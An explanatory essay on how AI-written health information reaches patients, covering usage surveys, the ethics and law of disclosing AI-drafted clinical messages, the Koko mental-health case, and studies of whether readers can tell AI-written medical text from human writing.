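# Why it matters whether health information was written by AI or by a person

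## How AI-written text reaches patients

People used to write the medical text that patients read, including doctors' letters, hospital leaflets and health websites. That began to change when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They now answer questions about symptoms, draft replies that clinicians sign, and write web pages and the summaries at the top of search results. Readers sometimes know that an AI wrote the text, but often they have no way to find out.

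### How an LLM writes, and why good prose stopped being a clue

An LLM assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that could follow the text so far. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities come from training on human writing, so the output mimics the patterns and styles of that writing. Developers then train the model further on ratings of its answers, which favours replies that raters find helpful and often replies that sound kind. Many chatbots can also search the web or read a medical record before answering. Even then, the model generates sentences in the same way, and an answer with the wrong dose reads as smoothly as one with the right dose.

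Readers have long used prose to judge the person behind it. Before LLMs, writing a clear, detailed page about liver tests took some medical knowledge and an hour of work, and a kind paragraph took minutes of a busy doctor's time. Readers could therefore infer a little from detail and warmth about who was writing and how much trouble they had taken. This was not strong evidence, since quacks can write well and plenty of good doctors write badly. An LLM produces detailed, warm prose on any subject in seconds, almost for free.

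The style of a health text no longer shows how much expertise or effort went into it, though this doesn't mean AI-written text is worse. For this reason, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) argue in *Accountability for large language models in health care* that health systems should never give an LLM clinical authority because its output is fluent. Patients can use other cues, and Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, list credentials, a person's role and their institution as the usual ones. These are hard to apply to a chatbot, which is neither a licensed professional nor an anonymous web page. Anyone can also put a credential on a text they did not write.

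### How many people ask AI about health

Most of the good figures are American, and each pollster counted something slightly different. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey by the Pew Research Center, and PBS cites an earlier Pew survey. The health policy organisation KFF published one poll in March, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), and another in June (KFF, 2026). West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a survey that Gallup ran with a health charity.

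| Source | When people answered | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBS, citing Pew | October 2025 | Getting health information from chatbots at least sometimes | about 20% |
| West Health | October to December 2025 | Having used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, March poll | February 2026 | Use in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, June poll | May 2026 | Use at least monthly | 29% |
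| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Ever using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

Somewhere between a fifth and a third of adults use AI for health information, depending on the survey question and the month. Growth is easier to believe when one organisation tracks the same measure over time, as KFF did. It found that monthly use rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% two years later.

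In the Pew survey, adults most often used chatbots to get health information quickly (28% of all adults), work out what was causing symptoms (25%) and understand lab results (20%). Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. However, NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among people aged 45 and older. Nearly all users call the information at least somewhat helpful.

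West Health reports that 84% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days still saw a provider, while 14% skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. The charity projects this 14% to about 14 million Americans, which doesn't seem to match its own estimate of 66 million users, since 14% of them would be about 9 million. Even the lower figure means many missed appointments, and presumably only some of them were unnecessary.

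The companies count differently, using their own worldwide logs. In January, Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported OpenAI's figure of more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about health. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gave a figure of more than 300 million a week. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because 40 million people a day could mean anything from 40 million to 280 million different people over a week, depending on how many came back. The July total also includes people who asked about "building a healthier routine".

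Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, published in October 2026, provides an outside check for the United States. It analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 adults had agreed to share. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects, and 49% of the participants had at least one conversation that dealt with it. The participants were volunteers who already used ChatGPT, so the 49% is not an estimate for the whole public.

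### Four routes

Suppose a patient's blood test shows a liver enzyme slightly above the normal range, and her next appointment is a week away. AI-written text about the result can reach her in four ways.

When a patient asks a chatbot, she knows that a machine is answering, and no clinician reads the reply before she does. Physicians check the model instead. OpenAI works with hundreds of them to write realistic health scenarios and scoring guides, and had physicians test its health feature before release. These are real checks, but they leave out what happens when an ordinary person asks the questions. Mourão and Juliasse cite a trial in which LLMs alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases, while members of the public using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using whatever sources they liked. The models in that trial are now old and the gap may have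 narrowed since, but testing the model alone can't show whether it has.

Patients who get health information directly from a chatbot have few parties to hold responsible if it is wrong. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace medical professionals, and encourages them to verify important information. Mourão and Juliasse describe an "accountability vacuum" when a hospital's triage chatbot misleads a patient, because the clinician did not write the advice, the hospital had approved the tool for something else, and the vendor disclaims clinical liability. When someone asks a chatbot at home, no clinician or hospital is involved, so only the company and the user herself could be responsible.

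**She writes to her doctor.** She sends the message through the patient portal, her clinic's secure website or app. In some hospitals an LLM drafts the reply, which the doctor can edit before sending it under their own name. In principle, this is the best-checked of the four routes, because a licensed person with access to the patient's record has read the text and is responsible for it. In practice, how carefully the doctor checks the draft depends on how busy they are. Mourão and Juliasse warn that review can become hurried or routine, and that reviewers give too much weight to output that sounds confident. They also point to older research on automation, in which the nearest human tends to be blamed for failures of the wider system. The hospital decides whether to tell the patient about the AI, and if nobody does, she has only the doctor's signature to judge by.

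When a patient finds a web page, book or video about health, an LLM may have written it. It may name no author or an invented one, who in the worst cases is presented as a doctor. She cannot tell whether anyone checked it. The publisher ought to be accountable for it, but she may not be able to find out who the publisher is.

Nobody has a good count of AI-written health information. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on English-language pages from across the web. It flagged 10% of a sample from July 2026 as largely AI-written or AI-edited, and over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT came out. Such software misses some AI text and flags some human text. In January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, it already flagged about 1% of .com pages, which gives some idea of the rate of false alarms. By January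 2026 it flagged 9% of .com pages but still only around 1% of .edu and .gov pages, which is hard to tell from error. A patient reading a government health page is therefore probably reading a person's work, but this is considerably less likely on a new commercial page.

When a patient types a question into a search engine, an LLM reads some of the results and writes a summary above the links. Chatbots that search the web do much the same. People may have checked the underlying pages carefully, or an LLM may have written those too, but no one checks each summary before it appears. The search company produces the summary, while the links below it lead to other organisations, so a reader can easily credit a hospital's website with a sentence that nobody there wrote.

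Google's version, AI Overviews, has had trouble with this example. In January 2026 the company withdrew its summaries for two searches about the normal range of liver tests, after the Guardian found some of the feature's health information misleading (Gizmodo, *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026). Google had said that the summaries tell people when to seek expert advice, but Gregory, in a later Guardian article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, accused it of playing down the warnings. "Google makes people click through before they find any disclaimer," said Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI, in the Irish Examiner's version of the article.

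AI summaries in search results probably also make the poll figures too low, because people who read them may well tell a pollster that they never use AI for health. YouGov found in 2026 that 24% of Americans turn first to a search engine for health guidance and only 8% to an AI tool. But the people who search may be getting AI-generated results without looking for them, as KFF pointed out in a passage quoted in HAP's *Chatbots and Health Advice* (2026).

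### One message, four degrees of AI authorship

Suppose the doctor's reply reads: "Your liver enzyme is slightly raised. Statins often do this, and it is usually harmless. Please keep taking yours, and we will repeat the test in six weeks."

The same three-sentence message telling a patient to repeat a test in six weeks can be produced in different ways. The doctor may have typed every word. An LLM may have drafted it with a repeat test in six months, and the doctor, remembering another drug the patient takes, changed only "months" to "weeks". The draft may have already said six weeks, and the doctor sent it unchanged. Or the clinic's software may have sent it at night with no human involved.

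The label "written by AI" clearly applies to the message the software sent and not to the one the doctor typed. For messages between these extremes, the share of words that came from the machine is a poor measure of what the patient might care about. In the edited draft, the one word the doctor changed accounted for all the medical judgement in the message. An unedited draft is even harder to interpret, because the log shows no edits whether the doctor compared the draft with the record and agreed with every line or sent it because forty more messages were waiting.

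### Trust, trustworthiness and the terms for telling people

*Provenance* means who or what wrote a text, who checked it and who answers for it. A *label* is the statement attached to a text about who or what wrote it, and it may be false. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed people health answers from professionals and from an LLM, some labelled correctly and some incorrectly. Readers trusted the LLM's answers more than the professionals', but they trusted answers less when they were labelled as AI. A study that varies only the authorship or only the label can therefore easily mislead readers about the effect of the other.

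*Disclosure* means telling the patient that AI was used, without asking permission. *Informed consent* is the patient's permission for care, given after she has learned what matters to the decision. A line about AI use at the foot of a portal message is only disclosure, because she has nothing to agree to or refuse. Disclosure also matters for informed consent when an LLM helps explain a treatment that she must decide on, because the order and emphasis of the explanation can sway her. Mourão and Juliasse want hospitals to tell patients when AI is shaping the information in this way.

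Trust is an attitude of the reader. Sun and colleagues use a definition from organisational research, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they are competent, mean well and keep to acceptable principles. Trustworthiness is whether the source is in fact competent and honest enough to rely on. Surveys measure only trust. In the West Health figures, 33% of recent users of AI for health trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and the rest were in between. In the June poll by KFF, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health advice, and 44% were not. We can't tell from either result how often the advice was right, or whether the confident people were any better at spotting errors.

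A patient needs *calibrated trust*, which is high when the advice is right and low when it is wrong. If a label makes her doubt every AI-written message equally, it protects her from wrong advice to ignore a failing liver, but it also makes her more likely to stop a statin she should keep taking.

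## Arguments over whether patients must be told

Most ethicists who write about AI in medicine think that clinicians have a duty to tell patients when they use it. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, calls this the "disclosure thesis" and rejects it. The paper is about software that helps clinicians diagnose illness and choose treatments, not software that writes to patients, so some of Hatherley's objections apply better than others to AI-drafted messages.

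An opt-out is a middle option between disclosure and consent, in which the clinic uses the LLM unless the patient objects. A patient who never reads the notice will receive messages drafted by an LLM under disclosure or an opt-out, but not under a consent rule. Of the four main arguments for telling patients, those from honesty, reliability and accountability support only disclosure, while the argument from consent would also require the clinic to ask permission.

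### Consent

A patient's consent is valid only if she knew the facts material to her decision. Many patients would decide differently if they knew AI had shaped the advice, so its use is one of those facts. A doctor who doesn't disclose it therefore doesn't have valid consent.

Materiality is a legal test, and the leading American case on it is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), about a young man whose doctor had not warned him that an operation for back pain could paralyse him. The court held that a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it when deciding on treatment. Cohen (2020) reports in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that roughly half of US states follow this test. The others use a test based on what a reasonable doctor would normally disclose, which is hard to determine when a technology is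 too new for doctors to have any customs about disclosing it.

A patient who sues must also show that the risk her doctor did not disclose occurred, and that she or a reasonable person in her position would have refused the treatment if told about it. Some states apply the doctrine only to surgery and other invasive procedures. A message telling someone to stay on her statin is very different from the cases that judges have decided.

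Doctors also rely on many sources and tools without telling patients. Cohen lists vague memories of medical school lectures, journal articles and how their last 30 patients fared. Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu of Stanford University made the same point in the medical journal JAMA, in a passage that appears in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025). Their examples are UpToDate, a service that summarises research for doctors, and programs that read electrocardiograms (ECGs). Clinics also paste standard paragraphs into letters, and hardly anyone thinks patients need to be told. In a focus group described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence in Real-World Health Care Settings*, one participant asked whether surgeons would need permission for each type of suture, and whether a doctor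 on call at night should disclose having looked something up.

Hatherley disputes a different step, arguing that a fact isn't material just because many patients would change their minds on learning it. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but doctors would still have no duty to disclose their sexuality. The legal test concerns a reasonable patient, and Hatherley thinks it is irrational to avoid good advice because software contributed to it.

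This argument seems hasty, because the way a doctor arrives at advice can affect whether it is right, while the doctor's sexuality does not. Cohen imagines a doctor who picks treatments with a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy. Any reasonable patient would want to know about that. A doctor who uses medical AI, by contrast, has, or should have, good reason to think it works, much as doctors recommend aspirin without being able to explain how it works. Whether the use of AI is material therefore depends partly on the evidence that the particular tool works, which patients rarely see.

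Cases about substitute surgeons better support the consent argument. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey man said he had asked for a particular urologist, but two of that doctor's colleagues operated instead. The court held that a patient has the right to know who will operate. If an LLM in effect chooses the treatment and the doctor just signs, the patient could complain that she too got a substitute. Cohen would use this analogy if forced to argue the patient's side, but isn't sure it works, because patients are less likely to expect a named doctor to do all the thinking than to expect a named surgeon to operate.

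Cohen concludes that US law generally doesn't require doctors to mention AI. There may be exceptions for surgery, opaque systems, systems that largely make the decision, and systems a hospital adopts to save money. The last exception could apply to message drafting if a hospital buys the tool mainly to save its doctors' time. Five years later, the law professor Sara Gerke took a similar view of the law in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). Gerke suggested "proportionate transparency", under which doctors explain more when AI has more influence on the treatment.

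The consent argument therefore fails for most portal messages, which don't ask the patient to agree to anything. It is stronger when an LLM explains a choice between treatments. Hatherley discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments likely to lengthen life above those likely to improve its quality. He replies that textbooks have biases too, and that a doctor who knows about the bias can allow for it. But if an LLM writes the patient a comparison of surgery and monitoring, she is exposed to the bias directly, and a doctor who checks only the facts could easily miss it.

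### Honesty

If the patient with the raised liver enzyme gets the message about her statin with her doctor's name at the bottom, she will assume the doctor wrote it, as readers of unlabelled messages generally do. The doctor knows this and could correct her assumption in one line. Leaving someone with a false belief that you gave them, about something they care about, is a mild form of deception, so the doctor should add the line. Hatherley quotes another ethicist, Frank Ursin, who wrote with colleagues that silence about AI "may amount to a form of deceit".

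This argument works even if the message is correct and the patient has no decision to make, so most objections to the consent argument don't apply to it. Hatherley says little about it, probably because a diagnostic program doesn't write messages in the doctor's name.

The natural defence of not telling patients is that a clinician who reviews a text adopts it. When people sign a letter that a secretary drafted, the signature means that they stand behind it, not that they wrote it. Mello's slides for clinicians, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, list a related argument against telling patients: they care about their doctors' judgments, not how doctors make them. On this view, if a patient thinks her doctor considers a statin safe, and the doctor does, she has no false belief that matters.

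The defence works for medical claims, because a doctor can adopt a claim by checking that it is true. It works less well for a sentence like "I've been thinking about how worrying this must be for you." That sentence is about the doctor, and checking it cannot make it true if the doctor hadn't thought about the patient before seeing the draft. Templates rarely cause this problem because most people can recognise a form letter, whereas an LLM's draft reads as though someone wrote it for this particular patient.

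Some people worry that telling patients about AI would make them value helpful messages less. According to Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary on the JAMA article, Mello, Char and Xu cite evidence that patients find AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' own but rate the same messages lower once they learn about the AI. Researchers quoted in HealthExec's *To tell or not to tell* argue that possible dissatisfaction doesn't justify keeping patients uninformed, and that hiding relevant facts would add to the power clinicians already have over them. The lower ratings also suggest that patients care who wrote the message.

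The duty to tell patients is clearest when they ask, though few know to ask. Cohen thinks a doctor who falsely denied using AI might be liable for failing to get informed consent, if the patient could prove the rest of her case.

### Reliability

LLMs and doctors tend to make different kinds of mistakes. A hurried doctor may be curt, mistype a number or forget to answer half the question. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) warns that an LLM's output can look authoritative while containing wrong facts, drug information or references. A reader who knows whether a doctor or an LLM wrote something knows which mistakes to look for, and is more likely to catch them before they hurt her. Mello, Char and Xu make this argument when they suggest that a patient who knows that AI drafted an email "may be more likely to question something that seems odd".

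A bare notice tells a patient very little. "AI helped write this" is true whether the LLM chose the advice or just fixed the grammar. Temsah and colleagues note that patients can know an LLM is involved without knowing whether it summarised information, made recommendations or largely shaped the decision. Hurley, Lang and Kostick-Quenet (2025), in *Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems*, identify three purposes a notice might serve: informing patients about their care, educating them and building trust, and meeting the standard for informed consent. They want more clarity about what clinicians should do if patients are to benefit. A line at the foot of a message might inform patients without educating them, building trust or meeting the standard for consent.

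One answer is to say more. Mello's slides list six things to disclose:

- that the organisation is using an AI tool
- what the tool does
- roughly how it works, including the clinician's part
- why the organisation thinks it improves care
- how the organisation monitors it
- what choice the patient has, if any

This would suit a web page that patients can look up, but nobody will read it under a reply about a blood test. A warning about specific errors might be more useful. The clinic could write that an LLM drafted the message from the patient's record, that the LLM had no access to test results from other hospitals, and that she should call if the dose differs from the one on her bottle. Only experiments can show whether patients would catch more errors with such a warning.

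A more basic objection is that patients shouldn't have this job at all. Hatherley argues that if a system is unreliable enough to need a warning, the clinic should restrict it or stop using it. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, likewise hold that a patient's consent can't justify using a tool that lacks good evidence. They are surely right about bad tools, but good tools also make mistakes, and so do doctors. Telling patients can still help, just as a pharmacist who checks every prescription still tells patients to read the leaflet.

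### Accountability

If the advice about the statin turns out to be wrong, the patient needs to know whom to question. If she believes her doctor wrote it, she will ask about the doctor's reasoning, when the fault may lie with the software or the hospital that installed it. Telling her about the AI would point her to the right people. Mello notes that an AI tool's errors may affect many patients. A hospital could blame carelessness for twenty complaints about twenty doctors when one faulty tool caused them all.

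But the patient can already question the doctor who signed. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) quotes guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, that a doctor who delegates part of the consent process is still responsible for making sure the patient has the information she needs. A notice that names an AI alongside the doctor doesn't give the patient anyone else to phone.

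Disclosure can also leave the patient worse off. Hatherley fears that clinicians, hospitals and developers will use it as a "buffer" against blame. Once they have told the patient about the AI, they can say that they did their part and that she should have checked. Careless use of AI would then look acceptable because the clinic had disclosed it.

How much a notice shifts the work of checking to the patient probably depends on its wording. "This message may contain AI errors, so please verify anything important" makes checking the patient's job, while "An LLM drafted this message, and Dr Shah checked it and is responsible for it" leaves it with the doctor, as long as it is true. To find a fault that affects many patients, the hospital mainly needs its own record of which messages began as AI drafts. The accountability argument is therefore a strong reason to keep that record and show it to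 patients who ask, but a weaker reason to put a notice on every message.

### Ask, tell or neither

Mello, Char and Xu try to turn these considerations into a policy for hospitals. They leave aside AI that works without human oversight, which is rare in health care, and ask two questions about each tool. The first is how great the risk of physical harm is, given how often the tool errs, how likely an error is to reach the patient, and how bad the result could be. The second is whether patients can benefit from knowing about the tool, either by opting out or by changing their behaviour.

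| | She can do little with the knowledge | She can opt out or act on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk of harm** | Neither ask nor tell | Tell |
| **High risk of harm** | Tell | Ask for consent |

An AI-drafted reply that says "Your refill is at the pharmacy, same dose as before" carries little risk, because a pharmacist checks the prescription and the patient can compare the new bottle with the old one. The clinic should tell her that AI drafted the reply, because comparing the bottles is something useful she can do in response. Mello, Char and Xu recommend telling patients about AI-drafted emails in general. One could argue that a refill notice gives her so little to act on that the clinic needn't tell her.

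Suppose a clinic uses AI to draft a message about a possible cancer: "Your scan shows a small spot on the lung. These are usually harmless, and we will scan you again in a year." If the patient should have been scanned again in three months, she could die because of the mistake. If she knew that AI had drafted the message, she could phone the doctor or ask for a second opinion. Because the risk is high and she can act on the information, the clinic should ask for her consent.

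But the risk that counts is what remains after a doctor has checked the draft. If the doctor compares it line by line with the radiology report, that risk is low, and the clinic only has to tell the patient. The same draft would require her consent if the doctor checked it carelessly, and she can't tell how carefully the doctor checked.

Stanford Law School's commentary chiefly objects that Mello, Char and Xu count human review as lowering the risk, but concede that busy clinicians and automation bias (the habit of deferring to a machine) may weaken that review. The commentary also doubts that hospitals can measure the risk, citing a 2025 survey in which 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that can't measure a risk will be tempted to call it low, because not telling patients takes no work. The commentary also finds it odd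 to argue both that patients are too overloaded for more information and that they will catch the AI's mistakes. This last point is a little unfair, since a patient who can't absorb notices about dozens of tools during a hospital stay may still be able to absorb one about an email.

Consent also has a practical problem. A clinic can't ask a patient whether it may use AI to tell her about the spot on her lung without revealing the spot. It would have to ask in advance, most likely when she signs up for the portal, in a form that she accepts along with everything else. Spector-Bagdady and London call this "front-door consent" and object that patients rarely read or understand such forms and often must accept them to get care at all. For news this serious, it would be simpler for the doctor to write the message or, better, call the patient.

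### What a patient who refuses can demand

Armitage (2024), in *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice*, takes the strongest position in favour of patients who want no AI in their care. Armitage argues that doctors must tell patients if LLMs will influence their care, and must be able to provide care without LLMs to those who refuse them. Armitage adds that this may matter less once LLMs are routine and widely accepted.

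Hatherley thinks that a right to refuse any involvement of AI is far too broad. Its defenders, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, base it on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that AI will take control of important institutions. Patients also had rational concerns about managed care, the American system in which insurers limit treatment to control costs, but those concerns gave them no right to be treated outside it. Refusal would also be expensive, because a hospital with machine learning built into its scanners would need a second set without it.

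Temsah and colleagues make a helpful distinction between a patient who wants the hospital to keep AI away from her data or treatment and one who wants a parallel service without AI. The first is asking the hospital to refrain from something, and her request deserves considerable weight, especially if she is worried about privacy or human oversight. The worry that nobody has tested the model on people like her also deserves considerable weight, and may be well founded. The second patient has a weaker claim because she is asking for staff, time and equipment that other patients also need.

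A patient's objection to AI-drafted messages is easy to accommodate, because the doctor can type the reply instead. The reply may be shorter or come later, but the hospital doesn't need to buy anything, so Hatherley's point about scanners has little force here. It has more force if the patient also objects to the LLM that summarises her record before the doctor reads it, or to an alert that monitors every inpatient for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Spector-Bagdady and London use the sepsis alert as an example of a tool that neither patient nor clinician can usually switch off.

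Temsah and colleagues advise doctors to find out exactly what the patient objects to, explain which uses of AI they can avoid and what the drawbacks would be, and write down what they agree. A patient can reasonably insist that her doctor write to her without an AI draft and that nobody give her worse care for asking, but not that the hospital use no AI at all.

### Three invented cases

If an LLM drafts a reply about a patient's rash and the doctor deletes most of it, corrects the diagnosis and rewrites the rest, none of the four arguments gives much reason to mention the LLM. The doctor made the decision and signed it honestly, few of the LLM's errors can remain, and the patient knows whom to ask. A notice saying that AI wrote the message would mislead the patient more than not mentioning AI at all.

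If a doctor sends an accurate AI draft without reading it and the patient does well, she has no legal claim, because nothing went wrong. The honesty argument still applies, since the signature implies that a doctor considered her question when none did. A standard AI notice doesn't fix this and may make it worse. UC San Diego Health's notice says that the named doctor "reviewed and edited" the message, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI*. On an unread draft, that would be a second false statement. Even a better notice wouldn't mean that a doctor had read the message.

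A nurse who knows the patient might write a good reply and send it under the doctor's name. If it is deceptive for a doctor to sign an LLM's words, signing the nurse's ought to be deceptive too, yet few people would be as upset. One explanation is that a trained person thought about the patient, and the patient could talk to that person if she knew who it was. The British guidance that Allen and colleagues quote allows doctors to delegate if the other person is competent and knows enough about the treatment. American courts can be stricter. In *Shinal v. Toms*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a surgeon had not obtained valid consent because he had left part of the explaining to an assistant.

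Delegating to people doesn't guarantee quality. Allen and colleagues cite a study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% of whom had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. A good LLM draft that a doctor has read carefully may well serve the patient better than that. The nurse's case suggests that patients mostly want a competent person to have considered their problem, and that asking "did AI write this?" is a rough way of finding out whether one has. Signing the message "from Dr Shah's team" would be honest about the nurse's involvement, but it would hide the LLM's as much as the doctor's own name does.

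### What Koko told its users

Koko is a non-profit service through which people in distress get anonymous support from other users. On the chat platform Discord, a program called Kokobot asks users what is wrong, passes their answer to a volunteer and returns the reply. In October 2022, Koko briefly let volunteers use GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, to write replies, which they could send, edit or discard, according to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*. About 4,000 people received the resulting replies. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reports that Koko offered the option on 30,000 posts and that volunteers accepted about half the time, whereas Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* puts the number of AI-assisted messages at 30,000.

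In January 2023 Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that users had rated these AI-assisted messages higher than those people wrote alone, but that the approach "didn't work" once people learned a machine had helped write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had hidden the AI's role and then revealed it. Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko had not informed the 4,000 people first.

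Morris then gave a different account. In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling and Then Realizes* (2023), he said that each message carried the words "written in collaboration with kokobot" and that Koko had introduced users to the idea when they joined. He told Gizmodo that the "people" who learned about the machine were himself and his team. If so, the Koko case doesn't show how users react when they find out, although *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* and others have presented it as if it does.

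Even on Morris's account, users probably did not understand that software might have written the messages they received. They knew Kokobot as the program that asked them questions and delivered their messages. They could easily have taken "written in collaboration with kokobot" to mean that the bot had helped someone fill in a form, since the line doesn't mention that software may have composed every sentence. Koko also promised "real people who truly get you" in its welcome text on Discord. A doctor's signature only implies who wrote a message, but Koko told its users outright, and one vague line is not enough to correct that. The explanation that users saw on joining might settle the question, but neither Vice nor Gizmodo quotes it. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the ethicist Art Caplan found it unclear whether users knew, and considered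 the experiment highly unethical if they didn't.

The defence that a reviewer adopts AI-written text as their own is also weaker for Koko than for a clinic. Koko's volunteers were not clinicians, so their review added no expertise. They were also anonymous, so recipients had nobody to question. The linguist Emily Bender asked in Vice whether Koko was pushing all the accountability onto the volunteers who chose the AI option.

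Koko was also running an experiment, which no ethics board reviewed, and consent to an experiment is a separate issue from labeling messages. Morris said that everyone consents when they use the service, and that a university doing the same study would have been exempt from the usual consent rules. Edwards first reported that such research was illegal without consent, then corrected this because the law covers only federal research. The label came too late to give users a choice, because a volunteer had already passed their post to GPT-3 by the time they read "written in collaboration with kokobot".

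## Whether readers and software can identify AI-written medical text

A patient who gets no label, or one as vague as Koko's, can still try to tell from the text whether a person or AI wrote it. In experiments, readers' accuracy has ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Software can do better than people on long English texts, but portal messages are often short, and a clinician may have edited the AI's draft.

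### What readers can tell

*Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023), an early study, comes closest to testing a patient's situation. The researchers took ten questions that patients had sent to one of them, a clinician, and had ChatGPT write answers of about the same length as the clinician's. They showed 392 American adults each question with one of its two answers. The participants knew that five of their ten answers came from a clinician and five from a chatbot, and they could earn up to $3 extra by guessing right. They correctly identified 65.5% of the chatbot's answers and 65.1% of the clinician's, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

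The share of right guesses ranged from 49% to 85.7%, depending on the question. In the sample pair, about prediabetes, the clinician's answer rambles a little and ends by mentioning group classes at the YMCA, while ChatGPT's moves in order from diet to exercise to weight. The researchers had removed two clues by correcting the clinician's typos and cutting ChatGPT's advice to consult a provider. Real patients would have those clues, but they wouldn't know that half their messages came from a chatbot or be paid to identify which ones.

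People who aren't looking for AI-written text seem to assume that a person wrote what they read. In *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave asthma advice to 519 health professionals and relatives of children with asthma in Shanghai. Each participant saw either published expert advice or material from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said at the end who had written it. Of those who read the experts' text, 80.6% said that people had written it, but only 7.3% of those who read the AI's text recognised it. A figure for one kind of text means little without the figure for the other, because somebody who always answers "a person" gets every human text right without any skill at telling the two apart.

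Health professionals can err in the opposite direction. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals recognised 73% of an LLM's replies to patients but only 50% of doctors' replies. They identified more of the AI's messages than Nov's participants did, partly because they were more inclined to suspect that any message was AI-written.

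Expertise in the subject doesn't help much either. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) asked 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists to read advice on readers' problems from a Swedish newspaper. Experts had written half of the advice and GPT-4 the other half. The clinicians identified the source correctly 45% of the time, which was not statistically different from chance. GPT-4 had 20 of the newspaper's columns to draw on, and the researchers removed signs of AI writing such as bullet points. The result therefore applies more to AI text meant to pass as an expert's than to unedited chatbot output. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and therapy users identified the source of similar answers at a rate well above chance, though with some difficulty.

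In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internists read 62 discussions of difficult cases, half written by physicians for the *New England Journal of Medicine* and half by an AI system called CaBot. They identified the right source 26% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the internists probably noticed differences but drew the wrong conclusion from them. One saw "human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the physician's.

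### Newer models

Two tests from 2026 used much newer models and produced conflicting results. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six senior British diabetes specialists answer patients' questions about glucose readings, then judge one another's answers alongside GPT-5.1's. The specialists identified the source correctly in 80.7% of ratings, or 87.5% excluding those where they said they were unsure. Five of them did very well and the sixth did no better than chance.

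Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, gave eight urologists 60 summaries of research papers. Fifteen were the papers' original, human-written summaries, and three commercial models had written the other 45 from the same papers. The urologists recognised 49.3% of the AI summaries and 62.4% of the human ones. They recognised 56.8% of the summaries by GPT-5.5 but only 40.0% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so any overall figure for "AI text" depends on which models a study includes. Urologists who felt sure were right no more often than the others, and the eight agreed no more than chance would predict about which summaries were AI-written.

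Length probably explains part of the gap between the two tests. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 211 words and the diabetes specialists' averaged 73, although the researchers had suggested 150 to 250. A specialist who knows how briefly colleagues write can recognise the AI by its answers, which are three times as long. The urology summaries, by contrast, all had the same four headings, and the models were told to write 230 to 250 words (which they often exceeded). *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) found a more extreme case. Three doctors judged answers to 70 questions about drugs sent to a German hospital's advice service. The older GPT-3.5 typically wrote 186 words to the physicians' 77, and the doctors recognised it at least 98.6% of the time. It also made mistakes that no pharmacologist would, such as describing Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller.

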